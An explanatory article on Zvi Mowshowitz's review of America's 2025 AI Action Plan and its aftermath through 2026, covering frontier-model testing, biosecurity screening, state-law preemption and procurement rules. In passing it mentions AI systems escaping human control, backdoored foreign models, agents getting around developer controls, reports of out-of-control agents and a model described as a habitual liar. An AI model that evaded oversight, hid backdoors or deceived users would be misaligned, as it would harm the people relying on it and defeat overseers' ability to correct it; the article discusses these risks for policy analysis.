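# Zvi Mowshowitz's Review of America's AI Action Plan

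## What was the AI Action Plan, and how did Mowshowitz review it?

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is a policy document that the White House published on 23 July 2025. It lists about a hundred steps for federal agencies to take so that the United States stays ahead of its rivals, especially China, in artificial intelligence. In the days after its release, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it section by section in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, a post on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The praise in his title may seem surprising, because he believes that advanced AI could kill everyone and the plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI.

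### Where the plan came from

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, through Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He had just repealed the main Biden-era order on AI safety, and the new order gave officials 180 days to write a strategy. The job went to the President's science adviser, the "AI and Crypto Czar" and the national security adviser, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025). By July, those posts were held by Michael Kratsios, who also ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State. All three signed the plan.

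OSTP first asked the public for ideas. The request, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, sought ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies, so respondents could guess what kinds of proposals would be considered. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* reported over 8,000 comments when the consultation closed on 15 March 2025; later counts passed 10,000. Many of the ideas made it into the plan. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, noted that the plan adopted prominent submissions' calls for support for open models, faster permitting, overriding state and local rules, and federal research into the inner workings of AI models.

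Dean Ball, then OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, was the plan's main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a launch-day post on his newsletter, Ball (2025) described the plan as a list of steps that agencies could take over one to three years with existing money and legal powers. He also defended the rounds of internal comment that federal documents go through, writing that the plan would have been far weaker without the agencies' input.

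### What it contains and what force it has

The body of the plan has three parts, called pillars. The longest, "Accelerate AI Innovation", has fifteen sections, on topics including repealing regulations, retraining workers and getting federal staff to use AI. It also supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight sections, on topics such as permits for data centers, the electric grid, chip factories, cybersecurity and the supply of electricians.

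The seven sections of the pillar "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" combine two aims, selling American AI to allies and tightening export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain countries advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The last two sections cover dangers. One proposes government evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, would do most of that work. The other proposes synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA or RNA to order would check both the sequence and the customer, to stop anyone from buying the makings of a pathogen.

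Published counts of the recommendations differ. The White House (2025) announced "over 90 Federal policy actions". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a think tank's audit of the plan's progress, uses a count of 103. Counting every bullet under the "Recommended Policy Actions" headings in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the text, also gives 103, with 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. One of those bullets, about keeping national-security evaluations up to date, appears word for word in two sections, and several others contain more than one task. "Over 90" is probably a looser description of the same list.

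The plan is a set of recommendations, not a statute or an executive order. A typical bullet names a lead agency and describes a task, often with a verb like "convene", "explore" or "consider", and the agency then has to find the authority, staff and money. CSET stressed that the key proposals are only proposals, and that they stay within the tools available to the federal government. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, liked much of the document but also wrote on launch day that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

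The plan's call for new export controls on the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines changes nothing for exporters until the Commerce Department writes a rule. Its call for federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders needs new funding conditions and someone to enforce them. Other items depend on utilities, builders, foreign governments and others that no agency controls. A year later, the Wilson Center concluded that executive action alone could not finish much of this work and urged Congress to provide lasting authority and funding.

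A few recommendations did get legal force at once, because Trump signed three executive orders to go with the plan:

- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" took up the permitting proposals in the second pillar.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for selling packages of American chips, models and software abroad.
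- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" set conditions on the language models that agencies may buy.

Even these orders instruct agencies. They reach AI companies indirectly, through permits, financing and government contracts.

### Why Mowshowitz expected worse

Mowshowitz writes long, opinionated posts on AI news and policy, in which he quotes other people at length and argues with them. He takes seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. He worries most about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop such systems. He writes in an aside in the review that "the most likely winner of the AI race are the AIs." The argument is that if companies build minds smarter and more competitive than humans before anyone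 knows how to control them, it may matter little which country built them first. Catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or worse, also includes deliberate misuse, and Mowshowitz calls engineered biological threats the biggest practical danger in the near term.

Given his views, Mowshowitz had little reason for optimism in the first half of 2025. He had reviewed several AI companies' submissions to the consultation. He considered Anthropic's a "least you can do" agenda with many thoughtful details, though he disliked how far it sidelined existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable). He thought OpenAI's was far worse. In *OpenAI #11*, he objected to its language about a race against the Chinese Communist Party and to its requests for relief from state AI laws and from liability. He accused the company of "vice signaling", meaning advertising its own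 bad intentions to an audience that would like them.

A week later, Mowshowitz covered two more submissions in *More on Various AI Action Plans*. He classed Google's as "Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying" and mostly liked the list from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He complained that both left out existential risk, but he could see why, since everyone had to balance saying what needed saying against saying it in a form the administration would listen to. He suspected the Institute for Progress of including proposals that would help against existential risk and presenting them as good ideas anyway, and he admitted to having done some of this himself. He later read the Action Plan similarly, as an attempt to prepare for AGI by people who were not going to use the word.

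Congress had also considered a moratorium that would have barred states from regulating AI for a period of years. The idea had corporate support. OpenAI and Google had both asked the administration to override state laws on frontier models, and several large companies had complained of a "patchwork" of rules. Congress dropped the proposal in summer 2025 after pushback. Mowshowitz thought it had come close to happening. He was alarmed that it targeted state AI regulation in general, though he would have accepted action against particular bad laws. He also distrusted the usual argument that one federal standard is better than fifty state ones, because in his experience the people who make it often want a federal standard that permits everything.

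After the vote, Trump again called for a single federal standard at the plan's launch event, telling the assembled industry that "you can't have one state holding you up". The plan takes a milder approach. It directs agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related funding, but leaves states free to pass "prudent laws". CSET thought this closely resembled the failed moratorium and wondered whether the executive branch would meet the same resistance.

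The administration's recent willingness to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which Mowshowitz opposed, also helps explain his low expectations for the plan. He wrote afterwards that he had been "very worried this would be net destructive".

### How the review works

The review appeared no earlier than 24 July 2025, because it responds to a statement by Democrats in Congress objecting to executive orders "announced yesterday". Mowshowitz follows the plan's order, and under each heading he lists the recommended actions in numbered, condensed paraphrases. He then comments on them, sometimes in several paragraphs and sometimes in a couple of words ("Okay, sure"). He quotes a recommendation in full when he thinks the wording deserves it, as with a proposal that the Defense Department secure priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which he calls "very good and important". The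 paraphrases are easy to read, but they often leave out the agency in charge, which is a real loss because the plan's main function is to assign tasks to agencies.

From the start, he also tries to ignore the plan's political jabs where they have no bearing on its proposals, and to judge the proposed actions instead. He separates substance from rhetoric throughout the review, which largely explains why his conclusions differ so much from some of the early coverage. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) summed up the plan as a green light for industry to move as rapidly as it wants. Mowshowitz sees that message too. He describes the introduction as "Full Racing Mindset" and questions its promise that winning the race will bring a golden age ("Not can. Will."). But he gives the message much less weight than what CAISI or the Commerce Department would do if they followed the recommendations.

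Mowshowitz's review covers all but one of the plan's thirty sections. It has 26 entries, mostly because he merges sections that overlap. He combines three sections on science into one entry, and the sections on AI in civilian government and in the Defense Department into another. The section he leaves out is on high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. It asks for technical standards for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, and for wider use of classified computing. He gives no reason for skipping it. He seems unlikely to have disagreed with it, because a few months earlier he had welcomed the Institute for Progress's idea of a pilot for a highly secure data center. He may have overlooked it, since the post is very long.

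After the last pillar, Mowshowitz turns to other people's reactions, from Democrats in Congress to Anthropic, Elon Musk's company xAI and various AI safety researchers. He is most interested in why people who fear AI and people who want it built as fast as possible were both pleasantly surprised, and he offers three explanations. First, the worried, as he calls those who fear AI, look mainly at actions, while many of the unworried look at the mood, and the plan combined fairly careful actions with a defiant mood. Second, the two groups agree on more than they usually admit about what to do next, for instance on electricity supply and making AI reliable enough to use. Third, the plan was competent work, which people on both sides could recognize.

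Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, also described the plan's reception as surprisingly positive, but warned that the plan's ambition might make it hard to carry out. The podcasters Nate Silver and Konnikova judged the plan "not bad?" in *America's New AI Strategy* and listed Mowshowitz's review as further reading.

Mowshowitz considers the plan "net helpful", with many good ideas, several of which he had not expected, but too little force behind most of them. He worries about its policing of ideological bias in AI models and its pressure on state laws, but he thinks the larger fault is what it leaves out, including any mention of AGI or loss of control. He judges the plan partly by what could be expected of the administration that produced it, and found it hard to imagine a much better one winning approval "given who was doing the approving".

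## Why did he praise the provisions on evaluations, biosecurity and safety research?

Mowshowitz gave some of his warmest praise to five sections that he thought would help with dangers the plan never names. They call for research on how AI models work, better government testing, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and preparation for AI failures. The plan justifies most of these measures by national security and agencies' need for reliable AI, and Mowshowitz was happy to accept those reasons. He wrote that the concerns stated for the tests on frontier models "exclude the most important ones" but that "what matters is what we do".

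He also argues more generally that, at current margins, "security is capability". Nobody can deploy an AI system they cannot rely on, so he thinks the country should spend vastly more on evaluations and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He thinks this holds even for someone whose only fear is losing the race to China. He concedes that safety would conflict with rapid progress at some point, but he does not think the United States is near that point.

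### Measuring AI

The plan covers evaluations in two places, with different purposes. "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", in the first pillar, is mostly about measurement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with the law. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would support the science of measuring AI, and CAISI would host meetings on the subject at least twice a year. The plan also proposes testbeds, where researchers can test AI in secure, real-world settings, and a NIST-run consortium to develop new metrics.

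Mowshowitz called these provisions "good stuff", though he first cautioned that evaluations often end up only helping companies build more capable models, because a test that exposes a model's weaknesses also shows its developer what to fix. He treated this as a selling point, since it gives people who mainly want faster progress a reason to support the tests too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and rejected the plan as a whole, saw the same feature as a reason to oppose the section. In a reply to the review, he objected that the section funds only better metrics for companies to optimize against, which would speed up progress, and not tests for risk. The text in AGORA partly supports him. The testbeds are meant to help researchers take new systems "to the market" and the consortium's metrics to "promote the development of AI", and none of the five recommendations mentions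 dangerous capabilities.

But Habryka's description does not fit everything in the section. It also covers guidelines for checking whether an agency's AI complies with the law, which are not a way to make models more capable, and suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The acceleration he feared also seems likely to be small, because the leading companies already have the money and commercial motive to build their own benchmarks. The safety benefit is indirect, because it depends on the government later using what it learns about measurement to look for dangers.

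### Testing frontier models for danger

The plan's actual risk tests are in the third pillar. CAISI would work with developers and agencies that have expertise in the relevant threats, and would lead evaluations of frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan's reasoning is that American models are currently the most capable, so the risks found in them preview what foreign adversaries will soon have.

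CAISI would also examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways to take control of a system or change its behavior) and compare their capabilities with those of American systems. Another section would have CAISI check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Mowshowitz liked that idea but wanted CAISI to study the models' behavior more broadly, which these examinations would partly do. The remaining recommendations are to recruit leading AI researchers into government and to keep the national-security evaluations up to date.

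Mowshowitz's verdict was "Excellent". He asked how the government would make sure that it tests models before release and not afterwards, and what it would do if it found something.

The plan answers neither question. CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, so a company could refuse, or hand over a model only after launching it. The plan sets no level of danger at which anyone has to act, and gives CAISI no power to delay a release. It doesn't specify what should happen if CAISI finds that a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

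About a week later, in *The Week in AI Governance*, Mowshowitz found a further reason for concern in remarks by Kratsios, the President's science adviser, as summarized by the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford. According to the summary, CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, would now focus on metrology, the science of measurement. It would develop technical standards for evaluating models and leave aside "vague notions of 'safety'".

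Mowshowitz thought CAISI could do useful work of this kind, but he worried that officials who dismiss the most important safety problems as vague would come to treat whatever they cannot measure as unreal. That could easily happen with loss of control, which is much harder to test for than the ability to write malware. Wildeford's summary is second-hand, though, and it describes a narrower job for CAISI than the plan does. Under the plan, CAISI would test for weapons and cyber risks and also work on standards.

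### Early access to new models

CAISI partly answered the question about timing on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The agreements covered national-security risks and allowed testing in classified environments.

The White House was considering something stronger. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. After weeks of internal conflict, Trump signed a much weaker order on 2 June, without the usual ceremony. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

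1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
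4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government can test models before release, but only when companies agree. Officials and trusted partners can then use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses in hospitals, banks and utilities before attackers get hold of it. That would help with hacking, where defenders can often patch a flaw once they know about it. But the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so the government could not use it to stop the release of a model that showed alarming capabilities in testing.

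The order is also narrower than the plan because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping design a pathogen would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. The NSA director has the final say on which models qualify, whereas the plan had put CAISI in charge of frontier testing.

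The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It discussed the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

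There are good reasons to keep parts of a hacking benchmark secret, since a published test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, pointed out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's disclaimer. Whether that description is fair depends largely on how free companies feel to refuse.

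The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check on mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors, because they do not depend on AI companies for money, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the designations more credible, but would not settle what the government should do about a dangerous model.

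### What became of CAISI

The plan's testing program also depends on CAISI being able to hire and keep good people. By October 2026, the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using a term the Action Plan had avoided. The center had only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

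The center had also lost two directors within months. The first was fired days after he was hired in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST was acting director. The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Control of the center was also shifting. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Former officials told the Associated Press in November that center staff had recently been asked to report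 informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money. ABC News gave no example of anyone changing a result, and the center had stopped publishing before the October move, so the move alone cannot explain why it stopped. Still, outsiders now have less information for checking whether political pressure affects the tests. The Action Plan does little to protect against this, because it does not require CAISI to publish its evaluations of American frontier models. Mowshowitz's review does not mention that omission, although it matters for his question about what happens when a test finds danger.

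### Biosecurity

Mowshowitz responded "You love to see it" to the section on biosecurity, his biggest practical worry for the near term. The section's main proposal is synthesis screening by companies that make DNA and RNA to order. AI might help someone design a pathogen, but they still have to obtain the physical material, which gives a supplier a chance to notice.

A supplier that screens an order compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews it, because some genes in dangerous organisms are harmless or closely related to genes in harmless organisms. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse, or alert the authorities. Both checks are needed because a legitimate vaccine laboratory may need a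 dangerous sequence, and a malicious customer may order one that looks harmless.

The plan would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use suppliers and synthesis machines with robust sequence screening and customer verification. The government would create ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" from suppliers. OSTP would also bring companies and agencies together to set up data sharing between suppliers. Without shared data, someone refused by one company could try another, or could split an order so that no single company sees the whole sequence.

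Mowshowitz condenses the main recommendation to "Require proper screening and security for any labs getting federal funding". This leaves out the enforcement clause, which is odd because his most frequent complaint about the plan is that its provisions lack enforcement. His summary also makes the proposal sound like a rule about security inside laboratories, when it is mostly about where they get their DNA. The plan names no lead agency for the requirement, so it is unclear who would enforce it.

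He called the actions "very helpful", but on whether they were sufficient he wrote "Oh, hell no". He did not explain what else was needed, though the plan's text has some clear gaps. The requirement is tied to federal research funding, so it does not directly cover foreign laboratories, or private companies and individuals without that funding. Suppliers that want federally funded customers would have a strong incentive to screen, and many would probably screen everyone, but a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that does not. The plan acknowledges part of this problem by calling for work with allies on international adoption later, as the tools and enforcement mature.

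A framework that OSTP issued in 2024 tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that attested to screening their orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days, and that work was supposed to be under way when the plan demanded enforcement. The June 2026 order on frontier models does not require screening.

### Understanding and controlling AI systems

The plan includes a short section on three kinds of technical research. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular answer. Control research aims to keep an AI system within set limits, and robustness research aims to make it behave properly even when it is given inputs designed to trick it. The plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain a model's output, and argues that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives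 are at stake.

The plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, lead a technology program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would also make the three topics priorities in a forthcoming national strategy for AI research. Several agencies and universities would organize a hackathon in which academics test how transparent AI systems are and look for security flaws and other problems.

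Mowshowitz wrote of the safety research section that he was "pleasantly surprised to see this here at all", and added, "I will say no more." He did not explain why he stopped there. He thought the plan tries to prepare for AGI without mentioning it, so he may have worried that drawing attention to the section's usefulness against loss of control would hurt it. Even Habryka partly approved of the section, mainly because of the work on control, although he doubted that interpretability or robustness research would help much.

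Although the section has a military purpose, the research could still help with Mowshowitz's concerns. For instance, a method for detecting when a model is hiding something could be valuable to both a general and a company training a more powerful model. But research on making today's systems dependable may not carry over to systems that are smarter than the people overseeing them. The plan also gives no budget, deadline or measure of success, so even a small program would satisfy its wording.

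### Responding to AI incidents

The plan's section on incident response is about limiting the damage when AI systems fail, especially in critical services. NIST, including CAISI, would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to the standards, procedures and equipment that response teams use, including the portable "fly-away kits" they can take to an emergency. The government would also update the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult AI and privacy officials as well as CAISI. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence would lead efforts to encourage information sharing about AI vulnerabilities.

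Mowshowitz thought the planning was "great" but that the steps were inadequate even for the practical problems they address. He wanted the government to prepare for a much wider range of very serious incidents. Habryka also liked the priority, but noticed that the plan treats incidents as accidents and does not discuss AI systems that cause trouble by acting on their own. This gap mattered more as companies deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. By the autumn of 2026, ABC News had described public anxiety over reports of out-of-control agents, and Trump had asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact.

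The June 2026 order addressed a related problem by setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the aim as finding and fixing such flaws "at scale". This could prevent many attacks, including those carried out with AI. It would be less useful if an AI agent got around its developer's controls, because responders would then need to know how to find every running copy, cut off its access and work out what it had already done.

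## What did he object to in the rest of the plan?

Mowshowitz usually complained that the plan did too little to support its good ideas. But he worried that its provisions on state AI laws and ideological bias were worded so vaguely that officials could take them much too far.

### State AI laws

The plan would have agencies limit AI-related funding to a state if its "burdensome" AI rules might make the money less effective, while respecting the state's right to pass "prudent" ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would look into whether state AI rules interfere with its own duties under communications law.

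Mowshowitz accepted the basic idea, since he thought agencies should already be asking whether a state can spend their money well. But he wanted to know whether "burdensome" would come to mean imposing any cost at all. He would be pleased if officials targeted rules that make it hard to build data centers and transmission lines, or algorithmic-discrimination laws, which hold companies responsible when AI decisions disadvantage protected groups. He would worry if they targeted laws like New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to plan how to prevent a catastrophe.

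Democrats in Congress also warned, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, that the plan could make states choose between protecting the public and keeping federal funds, with no federal rules to fill the gap. He thought the concern was fair, but that the danger came mainly from the rest of the administration, not the plan.

After the plan came out, Kratsios defended federal action by arguing that a patchwork of state rules hurts startups most, and he acknowledged that a lasting solution needed an act of Congress. Mowshowitz replied in *The Week in AI Governance* that a uniform federal standard would be great, but that the administration had no intention of seriously pursuing one. He considered "executive levers" against state laws a step down from the failed moratorium, and expected the argument to be about how aggressively officials would use them.

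They pulled fairly hard, at least on paper. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave several agencies a part in the effort:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to certain leftover money from a federal broadband program, as far as the law allows.
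- Other agencies would consider making grants conditional on a state not passing a conflicting AI law, or agreeing not to enforce one it already had.
- The FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.

The order goes well beyond the plan, which tied funding to whether a state's rules would interfere with the funded work. A state could now lose broadband money over a law about chatbots, although Commerce would have to explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband. The order also drops the plan's protection for "prudent" laws. Instead, it asks for draft legislation that spares state laws on a few subjects, including child safety and the state's own use of AI. Laws on catastrophic risk are not among the named exceptions.

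The Commerce list must also include laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. An official who disliked the RAISE Act could try to list it on those grounds, because the act involves reporting safety incidents to the state. So the order's text allows the kind of targeting that Mowshowitz feared.

The administration's main court action has been against the kind of law Mowshowitz was happy to see challenged. Trump's order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued over that law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that Colorado violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. The state agreed not to enforce the law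 against xAI until the court rules on a request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not tell the outlet whether the case was part of the work Trump had ordered.

Six months after the order, the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state itself or withhold money, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The broadband threat was hard to assess because about $20 billion of the money was on hold anyway in June, when the official in charge promised new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, her agency directed some of it to homes and businesses that still lacked service. Neenan's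 *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that further guidance would not come right away for the funds the order threatens, which are those for purposes other than building networks.

States kept legislating on AI regardless. The Associated Press reported that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously to make frontier developers hire independent auditors to check whether the developers follow their own safety policies. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have to register by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

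Congress has not helped the White House much either. In March 2026, the administration published a legislative framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach, while protecting children, intellectual property and free speech. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but leading members of both parties attacked it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators then worked on a draft that paired an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

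By 4 December, there were three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. One of the three came from Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the June draft. Mowshowitz was right that the administration would go further than the plan, but by late 2026 it had not stopped the states from regulating frontier AI.

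### The order against "woke" AI

The plan would have the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It would also remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Mowshowitz liked the removals because they left the guide neutral, but he worried that the purchasing rule could repeat the Biden administration's mistake in reverse. If each party demands its own version of "unbiased", developers may be unable to satisfy both.

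The executive order that put this into practice, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", reassured him. It sets two principles for the models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

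Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had thought through the neutrality principle. In his view, nearly all models turn out somewhat center-left and mildly libertarian because they learn from the same internet and the same reality. If developers may not steer their models' politics, the government will get models with roughly those views.

But he noted that complying is very easy. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its evaluations, specifications or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Under the order, officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The order also allows for technical limitations and permits exceptions for national security systems. He also thought it reasonable for a customer to care about accuracy, and joked that the truth-seeking principle looked more like a reason not to buy o3,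 an OpenAI model he considered a habitual liar. He predicted that procurement would not change in practice.

The order could also be read in a more worrying way. Sacks said that when people asked him how to define "woke", he told them the one person to call was the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, and the order's opening section lists "transgenderism" as part of DEI. One commentator asked what a "truthful" answer on that subject would have to be. Mowshowitz had cited Mackenzie Arnold's generally favorable view of the order, and Arnold replied that stretching truthfulness that far would be major overreach. Mowshowitz agreed that such arguments would be a reason to start worrying. He was warier a week later, after the FCC's chairman announced a "bias monitor" for CBS who would report to Trump.

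His prediction about procurement is hard to test from outside. If he was right, vendors hand over some documents and agencies keep buying the same models, which would look much the same as nobody enforcing the order. The prediction would clearly be wrong if an agency rejected a model over its politics after the developer had made the required disclosures.

He also took comfort in the order applying only to federal purchasing, but that limit has since become less reassuring. The December 2025 order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". In the Colorado case, the Justice Department accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Both steps extend the administration's ideas about truth and bias well beyond procurement, though neither restricts what a private developer's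 model may say. If a court or agency adopted those ideas, the effects would reach far beyond government contracts.

### Open-weight models

Mowshowitz liked most of the plan's help for open-weight models, which largely aimed to get computing power and other resources to researchers and startups. He objected to a proposal to "convene stakeholders" to get smaller businesses to use open models. He wasn't sure whether this meant getting them to choose open models over closed ones, which he considered a mistake, or just to use AI. The wording in AGORA fairly clearly supports the first reading, since the stated goal is to "drive adoption of open-source and open-weight models".

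Mowshowitz thought most small businesses would benefit more from closed models because those were better. He also thought China was far more competitive in open models than in closed ones, so a business that the government persuades not to use OpenAI, Google or Anthropic might start with an American open model and later switch to a Chinese one, such as Kimi or DeepSeek. He added that nobody can guarantee that an open model stays "founded on American values", a goal of the plan, because anyone can modify it after release.

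The plan makes a decent case for open models. Some businesses have sensitive data that they can't send to an outside AI company, but they can run an open model on their own machines. Startups can adapt one without depending on a single supplier, and academics often need the weights for their experiments. The plan also argues that open models could become global standards, in which case the United States would want the leading ones to be American.

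In *The Week in AI Governance*, Mowshowitz called the proposals on open models "almost reasonable" and worried more about how people would interpret them. He thought it would be "really bad" if people simply learned to cheer for open models, as a Wall Street Journal editorial on the plan had done. China was also promoting open models, and its own action plan, released days after the American one, called for open-source communities that cross borders. Mowshowitz thought one could reasonably read this as a request that the United States give away the areas where it was ahead.

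The proposal he objected to is mild, though. A few government meetings are unlikely to persuade many businesses to give up a closed model that works better for them, and his argument would be stronger against subsidies or purchasing rules that favored open models. His argument also depends on how good the American open models are, since a business that is happy with one has less reason to switch to Kimi or DeepSeek.

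### Chips and the "tech stack"

The plan's proposals on export controls pleasantly surprised Mowshowitz. One is to explore using location verification features on advanced AI chips to make sure they are not in "countries of concern". The Commerce Department would also work with intelligence officials to find where chips are being diverted, and would check more often on how buyers use them in high-risk countries that have no American export control officer.

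Another proposal would tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies restrict sales of the major machines but leave many of their sub-systems unrestricted, so a country that can't buy a machine may still be able to buy many of its parts. The plan would restrict those sub-systems too and press allies to adopt matching controls. Mowshowitz called both ideas "excellent", though he regretted how the administration had been treating the allies it would need.

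He was much more critical of the plan's main export program. Groups of companies would propose "full-stack" packages of American chips, models, software and applications, and federal agencies would help finance and arrange the sales. The rationale is that countries that cannot get American AI will come to depend on China's. Kratsios described the packages as a "turnkey solution", which would make it easier for foreign governments to buy American technology.

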